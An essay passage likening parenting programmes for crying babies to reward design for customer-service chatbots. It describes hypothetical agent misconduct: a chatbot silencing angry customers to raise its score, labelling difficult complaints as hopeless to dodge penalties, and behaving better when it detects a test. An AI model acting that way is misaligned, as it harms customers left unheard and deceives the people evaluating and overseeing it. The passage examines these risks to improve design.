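A chatbot that can't help a customer can pass them to a person, much as the programmes for parents allow a parent to walk away from a crying baby. Either step is harmless only if the distress signal still reaches someone who can act on it, so the baby has to be within earshot and the customer's case has to stay open. A company that marks its chatbot down for every customer who reaches a member of staff is penalising the safest thing the chatbot can do when it can't solve the problem.

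The programmes also teach parents to tolerate crying that nobody can stop, and designers can likewise avoid penalising an agent for distress it can't relieve. A chatbot can't repair a broken cable, so if it loses points for every angry message during a network failure, it can improve its score only by silencing people. Somebody other than the agent should decide which signals to exempt from the penalty, because the agent could classify any difficult complaint as hopeless, much as a doctor who blamed all crying on normal development would miss the few babies who are ill.

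Teaching is less likely to carry over, since it improved parents' knowledge without clearly making them less frustrated or preventing injuries. Unlike a health visitor, a developer can change the reward. Developers can also test the result far more easily. Injuries to babies are too rare for an ordinary trial to detect a change, but a company could simulate hundreds of thousands of conversations with a chatbot before releasing it. The results would be reliable only if the chatbot doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

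A break may not help a machine the way it helps a parent. After ten minutes in the garden, the father is calmer and can again act out of concern for his daughter. An agent that has learned only to reduce complaints would still have the same incentive to silence them after a pause.
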